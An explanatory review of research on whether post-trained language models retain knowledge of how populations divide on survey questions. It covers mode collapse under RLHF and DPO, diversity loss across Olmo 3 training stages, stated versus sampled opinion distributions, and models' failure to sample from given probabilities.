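# Whether post-trained language models retain knowledge of opinion distributions they no longer express

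## What it would mean to keep knowledge without expressing it

A large language model learns from text by millions of people who disagree with one another. Developers then train it further as an assistant, and the assistant tends to give nearly the same answer each time someone asks it a contested survey question. Researchers have been trying to find out whether the assistant still contains a fair picture of how people divide on such questions.

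Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine language models. One of them, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, although Americans are split on whether they approve of him and Democrats do not all agree either. On most questions, the model put more than 99% of its probability on one option.

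That result does not show what the model has learned about the public. A loyal party voter gives the same answer in every poll but may still know how other people answer. The difference between holding a view and knowing other people's views is obvious in a person but needs more explanation in a language model, because the model can express what it has learned about the public only through the same process that produces its own answers.

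### How a model arrives at an answer

In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of an interview, it continues with something a plausible interviewee might say, and another run may produce a different interviewee.

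Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example dialogues. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people choose, then shift the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the same kind of choices without a separate reward model.

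Base models and assistants compute their answers in the same way, which *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes for readers from psychology. The model splits the prompt into tokens. Each of several dozen layers then computes an internal state for every token's position, drawing on the states at earlier positions. A final linear step, the unembedding, turns the last layer's state at the last position into a score for every possible next token. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities. If the prompt is a survey question with options A to D, the model assigns some probability to each letter. Those four probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, form a sort of opinion distribution before the model has written anything.

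The user sees only one token from that distribution. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. At T = 0, the software always takes the most likely option, so even a model with a 40/30/20/10 split would answer A every time. Identical answers at that setting are therefore no evidence that the distribution has narrowed. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, so a split of 90/5/4/1 becomes roughly 64/15/14/7 at T = 2.

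Raising the temperature is therefore the obvious remedy for a narrow model, but it has two limits. First, as Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) point out in *Speak vs. Know*, it never changes which option leads, so it cannot correct a model that favours A when most people choose B. Second, the temperature needed may be higher than the interface allows. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The model's scores for the two options differed by 14.75, which makes the leading answer about 2.5 million times as likely as the other. Temperature divides that difference, and a 70/30 split needs a difference of 0.85 (the natural logarithm of 7/3), so the temperature would have to be about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

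### Two separate choices in every measurement

A researcher who wants a model's opinion distribution can ask without naming a group, which gets the model's default answer. The researcher can also tell the model to answer as a member of some group. This is called persona prompting, and Santurkar and colleagues tried it with their survey questions. A persona prompt can also include data about the group. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) gave models the group's real answer shares on five similar questions.

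Researchers also have to decide how to get a distribution out of the model. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) uses the question "How much do you trust vaccines?", with four options from "a lot" to "not at all". The model can write out the whole distribution, say 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, which is a stated estimate. It can also pick a single option repeatedly while the researcher counts the picks, which are simulated answers. The paper uses five of these, sampled at temperature 0.7. With so few answers, an opinion held by 10% of a group would be missing from 59% of samples, even if each answer came from the group itself.

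Reading the probabilities that a model assigns to the option letters avoids that noise but introduces a bias. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that models favour whichever option is labelled A. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) avoided the letters by letting models answer in free text and having another model sort the replies into the survey's options, but the sorting matched a human annotator in only 74% of cases.

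If a comparison changes both the group named and the method used to elicit answers, it is impossible to separate their effects. Suppose a model's default answer-token probabilities look narrow and its stated estimates for Democrats look good. The improvement may come from naming Democrats or from asking for percentages. Liu and colleagues held the group fixed and changed only the method. Averaged over three models, the top answer in the stated estimate differed from the top answer by token probability on 37% of questions from the World Values Survey.

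They call the stated estimate the model's "knowledge distribution" and the token probabilities its "behavior distribution". The first label is slightly stronger than the evidence supports, since an accurate percentage can come from knowledge of the group or from a cautious guess that happens to be close. How easily a guess can be close depends on how accuracy is measured.

### Measuring the distance from a real population

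The usual yardstick is total variation distance. For people's shares P and a model's shares Q it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|,

where the sum runs over the answer options. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Take a group that answers 40/30/20/10:

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Distance from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed answers | 90 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
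| The same at temperature 2 | 64 | 15 | 14 | 7 | 0.24 |
| Flat guess | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.20 |
| Stated estimate | 45 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 0.05 |

For the narrowed answers, the differences are 50, 25, 16 and 9 points, which add up to 100. Half of that is 50 points, or 0.50, which means half of the model's answers would have to move to other options for the shares to match.

The flat guess scores much better than the narrowed answers, even though it contains no information about the question or the group. A model could therefore score 0.20 on a question like this without knowing anything about either. This matters because stated estimates do tend to be flat. On a scale from 0 for a single option to 1 for an even spread, Liu and colleagues measured an average of 0.85 for stated estimates, compared with 0.75 for people and 0.32 for token probabilities.

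Sampling error also limits how low the score can go. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 draws from a group's true distribution would still miss it by 0.115 on average, so zero is not a realistic target for 30 simulated answers.

Many studies also report Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart ordered options are. Mistaking "a great deal" for "a fair amount" therefore adds less to the distance than mistaking it for "not at all".

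### Three senses of knowing a distribution

"The model knows how Democrats answer" can mean that the model can state the distribution, giving percentages close to the real ones when asked. It can also mean that the model can produce the distribution, so that its answers, sampled many times or read off as token probabilities, fall in about the right shares. Or it can mean that the distribution can be decoded from the model's internal activations with a probe, a small model trained for that purpose. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang did this for US demographic groups in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*

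Even in very simple cases, a model can fail to produce a distribution that it has access to. Meister and colleagues told models the probability with which a biased coin lands heads and asked for a flip. The probabilities that the models put on H and T were often far from the number in the prompt. The models came much closer when they wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the probability. Stating it was easy, though, because the number was already in the prompt. For a survey, a model has to supply the numbers from what it learned in training.

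Evidence for each sense can mislead. A model might state decent percentages by using a rule of thumb, such as that few people choose the extreme options, without having learned anything about the group in question. It might produce a wide spread of answers because it is responding to the order of the options. In decoding, the probe itself learns from survey data, so its success shows that the activations carry enough information to predict people's answers, but not whether the model uses that information when it answers.

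### Four explanations for a narrow default

At least four different things could be going on inside an assistant that answers 90/5/4/1 where people answer 40/30/20/10. They make different predictions.

| Hypothesis | State it? | Produce it? | Decode it? | Matching base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed expression | Yes | Not by default, but yes with a suitable prompt | Yes | Produces it without special prompting |
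| Faulty readout | Perhaps | Poorly, whatever the prompt | Yes | Produces it better, if post-training caused the fault |
| Lost representation | No better than a generic guess | No | No | A probe can decode it there |
| Never acquired | No better than a generic guess | No | No | Fails as well |

Suppressed expression is the mildest case. Post-training has given the assistant a default that a prompt can override. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Such a narrow default can be a useful fallback. They distinguish it from a loss of steerability, where the model can no longer take up a viewpoint even when explicitly instructed to, and note that neither implies the other.

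If the readout is at fault, the internal states contain the information, but the answer doesn't reflect it correctly. Laubrock compares this to two lenses in a row. The first encodes the input into an internal representation, and the second turns that representation into an answer. Post-training could leave the first unchanged and distort the second. The entry under stating is "perhaps" because writing "40%" and choosing option A are different outputs, and the fault may affect only one of them. Laubrock's experiments concern whether a human or an AI wrote a text and whether a statement is true. Unlike opinion questions, these have correct answers, so the results show that such a fault can occur but not whether it affects answers about opinions.

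A lost representation would be worse than a faulty readout, because no prompt could bring back what the weights no longer encode. It is also hard to establish from a model's answers alone. Dierking and colleagues separate "won't" failures from "can't" failures by showing a model two responses and asking which one fits a given viewpoint. A model has a "won't" failure if it picks correctly but does not follow the viewpoint when told to, and a "can't" failure if it cannot pick correctly. Because picking also depends on the readout, a "can't" failure fits either a faulty readout or a lost representation, and distinguishing them requires examining the activations.

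The remaining possibility is that base models never had much of this knowledge to lose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and averaged over the possible orders of the options to cancel the bias towards particular letters. The base models' answers were close to uniform on question after question, and on average no closer to the census than a uniform guess. This is a reason not to assume that pretraining on the internet must have taught a model how a population answers. But it falls well short of proving that the models lack this knowledge, because the questions concerned matters such as health insurance and income, not opinions, and the test measured only the probabilities the models gave to answer tokens. A base model could fail this test and still give good results with a probe, or in a format closer to its pretraining text.

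The explanation may differ from one population to another. An assistant might suppress what it learned about supporters of the two US parties but have learned almost nothing about a country that rarely appears in its training text.

### The base model as a control

Everything in the last column of the table depends on having the assistant's base model. If the assistant gives narrow answers, it may have become narrow in post-training or inherited the narrowness from the base model, and we can't tell which from its outputs alone.

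Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning can show clearly whether tuning introduced a preference. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, gives an example from outside opinion research. The base version of Google's gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of about 3% among 30 integers, slightly less than an even spread would. After instruction tuning, the probability was 99.96%, which leaves hardly any room to argue that the preference was already there.

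Some of the error is usually present in the base model. Jang and colleagues asked models to sample from five simple target distributions, and the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B missed them by 0.34 on average. Its base model missed by 0.19, so more than half of the error predates post-training. Post-training can also improve what a model expresses. When Laubrock tested judgments about negated statements, several base models answered poorly although probes could read the truth from their activations almost perfectly, and post-training corrected the answers.

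A difference between a base model and an assistant might come from the prompt rather than from post-training. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so researchers tend to prompt them differently. Jang and colleagues showed theirs three worked examples first, while Grief-Albert and colleagues put the question in an interview transcript. To test whether the prompt explained the difference, Jang and colleagues gave the base model and its tuned successor the same prompt in two model families, and the tuned model still did worse.

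Nobody outside the companies can run such a check on the strongest assistants because, as Grief-Albert and colleagues note, developers do not release the base models behind them. Outsiders can show that one of these assistants states a distribution better than it produces it, but not how much of that gap post-training caused.

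## How post-training narrows the answers a model gives by default

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that a reward model scores highly, while penalizing it for diverging from the model it started as. The mathematics of this trade-off shows what perfect training would do to a split opinion.

### The ideal solution

For a prompt x, Dierking and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to maximize as

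E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here y is an answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives it. The reward for that answer is r(x, y), and E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over answers drawn from π. The model as it stood before this stage gives the answer with probability π_base(y | x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved:

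KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. The positive number β sets how much the reward counts, so a large β means a weak penalty. Many papers attach β to the penalty instead, where it ends up dividing the reward. Below, β always multiplies the reward, and 1/β is the penalty weight.

The best possible solution is

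π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective, so it has the same ideal solution.

Suppose the starting model answers A 55% of the time and B 45%, and β times the reward gap between them is 5. The odds of A over B start at 55/45, or 1.22. Training multiplies these odds by e⁵, about 148, which raises them to 181. The model then answers A 99.45% of the time and B 0.55%.

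Anyone who knew the gap could reverse this by dividing the odds of 181 by e⁵, which gives 1.22 again, or a 55/45 split. The ideal solution reweights answers without erasing any, so it would be a clear case of suppressed expression. Raising the temperature is a less exact correction because it divides the log odds rather than subtracting 5 from them, so questions with different gaps would need different temperatures.

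### How a bare majority takes nearly everything

Whether a gap of 5 is realistic depends on the annotators and on β. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that annotators prefer A to B equal e raised to the reward gap. If 51% prefer A, the gap is ln(51/49), or 0.04. The gap need not reflect anyone's opinion on the question, since a taste for familiar wording (typicality bias) would also produce one. Starting from 55/45, the ideal solution is then:

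| Penalty weight (1/β) | β × reward gap | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.001 | 40 | nearly 100% | about 3 in 10¹⁸ |

With the same annotators, training can therefore leave the split almost unchanged or nearly eliminate B. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used weight for the KL penalty. At that weight, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The paper's proofs assume that training reaches the ideal solution, so the collapse they describe comes from the objective and not from poor optimization. Swapping the two distributions in the KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse at common settings.

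Other proofs identify different causes of the narrowing. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) considers groups that disagree about which answer is better, and proves that standard reward training and DPO amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. It attributes this to the KL penalty, in which a single weight controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how spread out its answers are. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward causes the narrowing and that the penalty only opposes it. Both explanations are consistent with the formula. Weakening the penalty so that the model learns more from the reward also weakens the only term that favours variety.

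A weight of 1 avoids the amplification in the table, but *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a bias remains. Xiao, Li and colleagues want a model's answers to match the annotators' preferences, so that a 51/49 split among annotators gives a 51/49 split in the answers. Their proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a model that can represent any distribution, and training that finds the best solution. Under those assumptions, training multiplies the annotators' shares by the starting model's shares and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The answers match the annotators' preferences only if the starting model was evenly split. If the starting model answered A 99% of the time and 90% of annotators prefer B, the trained model still answers A 92% of the time, even though the reward model represents the annotators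 perfectly.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's preference practically disappears. The collapse is complete only where the starting model gives an answer a probability of 0 or 1. When they sampled pairs of responses from Meta's Llama-2-7B, one response was very often far more probable than the other. They suspect length is the reason, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes long responses very improbable. Survey answers that are all one letter long don't differ in length, so this cause of collapse probably matters less for them.

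These proofs track the share of annotators who prefer to read an answer, while a survey measures the share of the public who hold an opinion. The two shares can differ. For example, someone who opposes a policy may still prefer an assistant that stays neutral about it.

Removing the starting model from the penalty would remove the bias, but the starting model also helps keep the text natural. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety alone, the small model OPT-1.3B stopped writing natural text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. Applying the bonus only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model kept the text readable and reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama-2-7B.

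*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer with some probability before training keeps some afterward. This is correct and does not conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues, who count a distribution as collapsed unless all the high-reward answers are likely. An answer with a probability of 3 in 10¹⁸ has survived only in the first sense. That sense is the relevant one for what a model retains, but it helps only if someone can still recover the original shares.

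### Why an actual network may not follow the formula

Recovering them is much harder than dividing by e⁵, partly because the "base" in the formula is whatever model entered this stage. In the standard procedure Xiao and colleagues describe, that is usually a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Even undoing the reward perfectly would only bring back that model's shares, which may already be narrow.

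The correction also has to be precise. If the scaled gap is 100, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' example, misjudging it by 1% turns a recovered 55/45 split into 77/23 or 31/69, depending on the direction of the error. Someone with access to the starting model could work out the exact correction for each question, but wouldn't need it, because they could read that model's answers directly.

For survey questions, there may be no single gap to look up and subtract. The formula solves each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one question changes its answers to others. Dierking and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions about cultural values and found that the shift carried over to held-out topics and to free-text answers. An assistant's narrow answer on abortion or immigration could therefore come from rewards for quite different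 prompts.

Training also doesn't reliably reach the ideal solution. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, equally for writing "1" or "2" in the right format. With equal rewards, the formula leaves the odds between the two unchanged from the starting model, whatever the penalty weight. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, so those runs could have reached the optimum if that initial preference was strong enough. But the formula never makes the less likely answer the favourite when rewards are equal, so any run that settled on 2 had missed the optimum. A plausible reason is that this kind of training learns from the model's own samples, so nothing raises an answer's probability once it stops appearing among them.

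Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum. It minimizes −log π(y* | x), where y* is the example answer for prompt x. If each prompt has only one example answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with probability 1. Every other answer then has probability 0, and multiplying by a finite factor cannot raise it. If the training data instead answered the same question A in 55% of cases and B in 45%, the optimum would be 55/45. In practice, training with one answer per prompt stops before the other answers reach zero probability, but how much they keep depends on the details of the run and no longer follows their starting shares in any known way.

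### Where diversity falls in Olmo 3

Which of these optima matters more in practice depends on where models lose their variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that includes a saved model from every training stage. They compared 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, code, fiction and questions on contested topics.

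The models form three lineages that share one base model:

- Think learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning uses about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models. DPO follows, then reinforcement learning with rewards for checkable results and no KL penalty.
- Instruct answers directly. It starts from the fine-tuned Think model and goes through the same three stages, with fine-tuning data from a wider range of sources.
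- RL-Zero consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6. Their main measure is the average distance between vectors that represent the answers' meanings. A related score estimates how many distinct answers the 16 amount to. They also counted distinct word sequences and used a classifier to check whether the answers contradict one another.

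The table shows each change in the main measure as a percentage of the base model's diversity. PRISM is one of the two tasks on contested topics. Its rows are calculated from the scores Karouzos and colleagues report for each model.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
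| RL-Zero, all tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | 0 | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | none | none | −5 | 95% |

On average, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, and 16 from the finished Think and Instruct models to about 1.8. The answers became more similar in meaning but not in wording. In fiction, Think's stories became more alike even though their vocabulary became far more varied.

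In both lineages, most of the loss on contested topics had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which the reweighting formula does not describe. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that supervised fine-tuning pulls models towards the limited variety of the fine-tuning data, and that this effect is worse in larger models. If so, results from a 7-billion-parameter model may understate the loss in the largest assistants.

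The Instruct figures need careful interpretation because Instruct's fine-tuning began with a model whose answers had already narrowed. This fine-tuning regained a median of 40% of the diversity that Think's fine-tuning had removed. Training on broader data can evidently widen a model's answers again, but this result does not show whether the training uncovered the old variety or taught the model a new one.

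The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their diversity, although in theory the ideal solution with no penalty puts all probability on the highest-reward answers. This may be because they had not moved far from the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got 50% to 61% right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their rewards also did little to encourage changes in how they discuss contested topics. Reinforcement learning can narrow a model sharply where the reward bears directly on the task. On GSM8K, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity in the reinforcement learning stage alone.

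Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think gives similar answers because it reasons first, by inserting an empty reasoning section so that the model answered immediately. On PRISM, diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights, not the format, and that no task showed a recovery. The second claim is too strong, because diversity doubled on summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and more than doubled on one set of news articles. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the added variety may be bad writing. On contested topics, their conclusion holds for this one change of format, but other prompts, such as asking for several answers with their probabilities (verbalized sampling), might recover more.

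Few of these results concern survey opinions, and variety in free text is an imperfect measure of variety in opinion. Sixteen replies that each set out the same three viewpoints would count as nearly identical, even though all three are present. Some of the base model's variety may come from poor answers, since a language model judge chose the finished models' PRISM replies more than 90% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which perspectives disappear. On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, which could reflect either a real range of positions or inconsistency.

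Finding the narrowing in the weights also leaves open whether the missing answers are suppressed or lost, because a low probability for B, such as 0.55%, also comes from the weights. Karouzos and colleagues could not have detected that probability by sampling, because they drew each token only from the most likely candidates that together make up 95% of the probability. If A has 99.45%, it is the only candidate, so B never appears and the samples look the same as if training had erased it.

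## Stating a population's answers compared with sampling them

A model that never answers B may still be able to write that 10% of people would. Meister and colleagues measured how much difference it makes to ask a model for percentages instead of sampling its answers, using questions for which they had people's answers.

### The benchmark

Their questions come from three sources. The first, OpinionQA, draws on Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They took 100 questions at random from 500 that often divide groups, and compared the models with Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black respondents and white respondents. The second, GlobalOpinionQA, combines two cross-national surveys, and they took the 100 questions on which countries disagree most. For the third set, which tests whether the results hold outside politics, 346 crowd workers read summaries of books from a *New York Times*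 list of the best of the past two decades and rated how likely they were to read each book. The groups for this set were Democrats, Republicans, men and women.

Meister and colleagues gave the models each question in three versions. The first named no group, the second asked for an answer from a group such as Democrats, and the third also gave the group's real answer shares on five related questions. They chose five that were close in topic but differed in how people had answered, so that a model could not just copy the shares.

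For each version, they compared token probabilities, stated estimates and a third method, in which the model wrote 30 answers in a row (ABBBAABD and so on). The table gives the average distance from the real shares for five models from 2023 and 2024, across all three datasets and the two versions that name a group. Guessing equal shares for every answer gives a distance of 0.363.

| Model | Stated estimate | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities | Gap |
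|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |

Stated estimates came closest for every model. Token probabilities did worse than a flat guess for all three models that provide them. The last column is what Meister and colleagues call the knowledge-to-simulation gap:

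gap = (distance of the 30 answers ÷ distance of the stated estimate) − 1.

For Claude Opus, the gap is 0.325/0.226 − 1, or 44%. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap because its stated estimates were the worst of the five, so a small gap is not necessarily a good sign.

Some of the gap is sampling error, which averages 0.115 for 30 draws. If that error is independent of the error in the estimate, the combined error is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-3.5, this gives √(0.291² + 0.115²) = 0.313, almost the 0.318 it scored, so its gap may be due entirely to the small number of answers. For Claude Opus, the same calculation gives 0.254, so sampling error accounts for about 12 of the 44 percentage points.

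The small probabilities GPT-4 gave to less likely options carried information about how people answer. When Meister and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's token probabilities with the temperature that brought them closest to the real answers, their distance from those answers fell from 0.550 to 0.273, well below the 0.363 for a flat guess. This method can't be used on a new survey because it requires the answers in advance. The same correction reduced Llama's distance only to 0.469. A lower distance must have been possible, because a high enough temperature turns any distribution into a flat guess. Either the search stopped too early or some options had no recorded probability.

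### What naming the group adds

The benchmark also separates the effect of the method from the effect of naming a group. These are GPT-4's distances on OpinionQA, where a flat guess scores 0.381:

| | No group | Group named | Group named, with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.714 | 0.507 | 0.491 |
| 30 answers in a row | 0.389 | 0.238 | 0.204 |
| Stated estimate | 0.400 | 0.181 | 0.179 |

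GPT-4's stated estimates were no better than a flat guess until the prompt named a group, so asking for percentages was not enough to produce a good score. This is partly a result of the test's design, because one estimate for an unnamed population cannot match both Democrats and Republicans. The examples made little difference to GPT-4's stated estimates but greatly improved Claude Opus's score, from 0.238 to 0.146.

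On the books, naming a group made the stated estimates worse. Claude Opus's error rose from 0.210 to 0.285, compared with 0.223 for a flat guess. The models exaggerated how much Democrats read. On average, they gave a simulated Democrat a 25% chance of being very likely to read a given book, compared with 12% among real Democrats. With the five examples, Claude Opus's error fell to 0.207. The book data are also noisy, because each group's distribution is based on about 18 ratings per book. Even a perfect estimate of the wider population's views would differ from such a small sample by roughly 0.15, which is only about 0.07 better than a flat guess.

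Crowd workers did the same task on OpinionQA and the books, with four people estimating the shares for each question. Their average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated estimates and 0.259 for GPT-3.5's. Meister and colleagues don't find the models' results impressive, because people are poor judges of what the other party thinks and nobody would base a survey on such guesses. Workers who belonged to the group in question were not significantly more accurate than those who did not.

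### A failure that has nothing to do with opinions

In Meister and colleagues' coin test, GPT-4 could repeat the odds given in the prompt but could not turn them into matching token probabilities. Even when it wrote 30 flips in about the right proportions, the probability it assigned to heads varied from flip to flip.

A coin flip involves no opinion that post-training could have suppressed. If a model cannot reproduce a stated 70/30 split in its token probabilities for a coin flip, the same problem may explain its narrow answers to survey questions. At least part of the gap between stating a distribution and sampling from it is therefore a general failure to sample.

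Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sample from five simple distributions specified in the prompt. They tried eight prompts for drawing one sample at a time. Some included a description of the model's bias, some included examples, and some included instructions to reason step by step. The average distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked the same model to describe the distribution, the distance was 0.03. GPT-4o was clearly responding to the instruction, because swapping a 70/30 target to 30/70 changed its answer from A to B, but it gave the new answer every time.

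### Whether newer models can sample

Newer models also fail to sample in proportions they have been given or have worked out themselves. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven other models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. Below 50% the models almost always answered "0", and above 50% they almost always answered "1". Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum had almost no effect. In a betting game where the best strategy is to mix heads and tails in certain proportions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 worked out the right proportions and then nearly always played the more likely side.

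Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. A test with that many draws rejects even modest deviations, but the errors were large. On a 70/30 coin, seven models were off by 0.29 or more, about the error a model would make by always giving the more likely result.

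In another of their tests, six models each wrote 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat, and the prompt told them to match population shares from the US Census Bureau. GPT-4o made none of the people Hispanic, against a target of 20%, and 33.5% of them Asian, against a target of 6.5%. A preference for the most likely option cannot fully explain this, because always choosing the largest group would have produced only white people. Other biases can override the numbers in the prompt when a model has to work a distribution into ordinary text.

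Google DeepMind researchers found the problem in still newer models. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, picking each equally often so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always chose B or C. An attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model chose evenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash was just as exploitable. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

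#### Many answers in one response

Models do better when they write many answers in one response, and Yang and Zhang's results suggest that this is because the models adjust later answers to balance earlier ones. When they asked for two answers, the first was as one-sided as before and the second tended to compensate for it. With ten answers, the average came fairly close to the target, but the runs were too similar to one another. At a target of 15%, most models gave exactly one "1" in the great majority of runs, whereas independent draws would do so only about 35% of the time.

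This may also explain the more favourable result in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), which finds that larger models generate samples from a given distribution well, in some cases matching it more closely than a true random sampler does. Independent draws with the right probabilities would, on average, match the distribution only as closely as a random sampler does. Consistently doing better requires answers that depend on each other, as they do when a model writes them together and balances the counts.

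Meister and colleagues' 30 answers in a row are closer to a stated estimate than they look, because the model can adjust each letter based on the ones it has already written. Most simulations of survey respondents use a separate call for each person, so the model can't make that adjustment, and a gap of 9% to 44% probably understates the gap in those simulations.

#### What the models are missing

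If a model samples an answer without reasoning first, it only has to give the options the right probabilities, because the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model reasons first, it has usually settled on one option before the answer begins, so the final draw hardly matters and the randomness has to come from the reasoning.

Gu and colleagues tested the second way by putting a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt. The larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family divided that range into intervals of the right sizes, found the one that contained the number and gave the matching answer, so their answers followed the target distribution. On their own, the models lacked an unpredictable number to start from. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in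 52%. An assistant that can run code can use a random number generator instead, provided each call uses a different seed.

Post-training makes models worse at sampling. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit, with reasoning switched off, and read the token probabilities. The base version of Qwen3-8B assigned each digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the post-trained version assigned 66% to one digit and 31% to another. Olmo 3's base and Think versions differed in much the same way.

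Jang and colleagues tracked the loss through the training stages of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The average distance from their targets was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More training does not by itself cause this increase. A version of Qwen2.5 that continued pretraining on trillions of tokens without instructions sampled about as well as its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54.

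They also varied the size of the change that tuning makes to the weights:

θ = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base).

The parameter α sets how much of the change from tuning is applied to the model's weights. A value of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the tuning. For Qwen2.5, with the same prompt throughout, the distance rose from 0.20 at α = 0 to 0.46 at α = 1 and 0.52 at α = 1.25.

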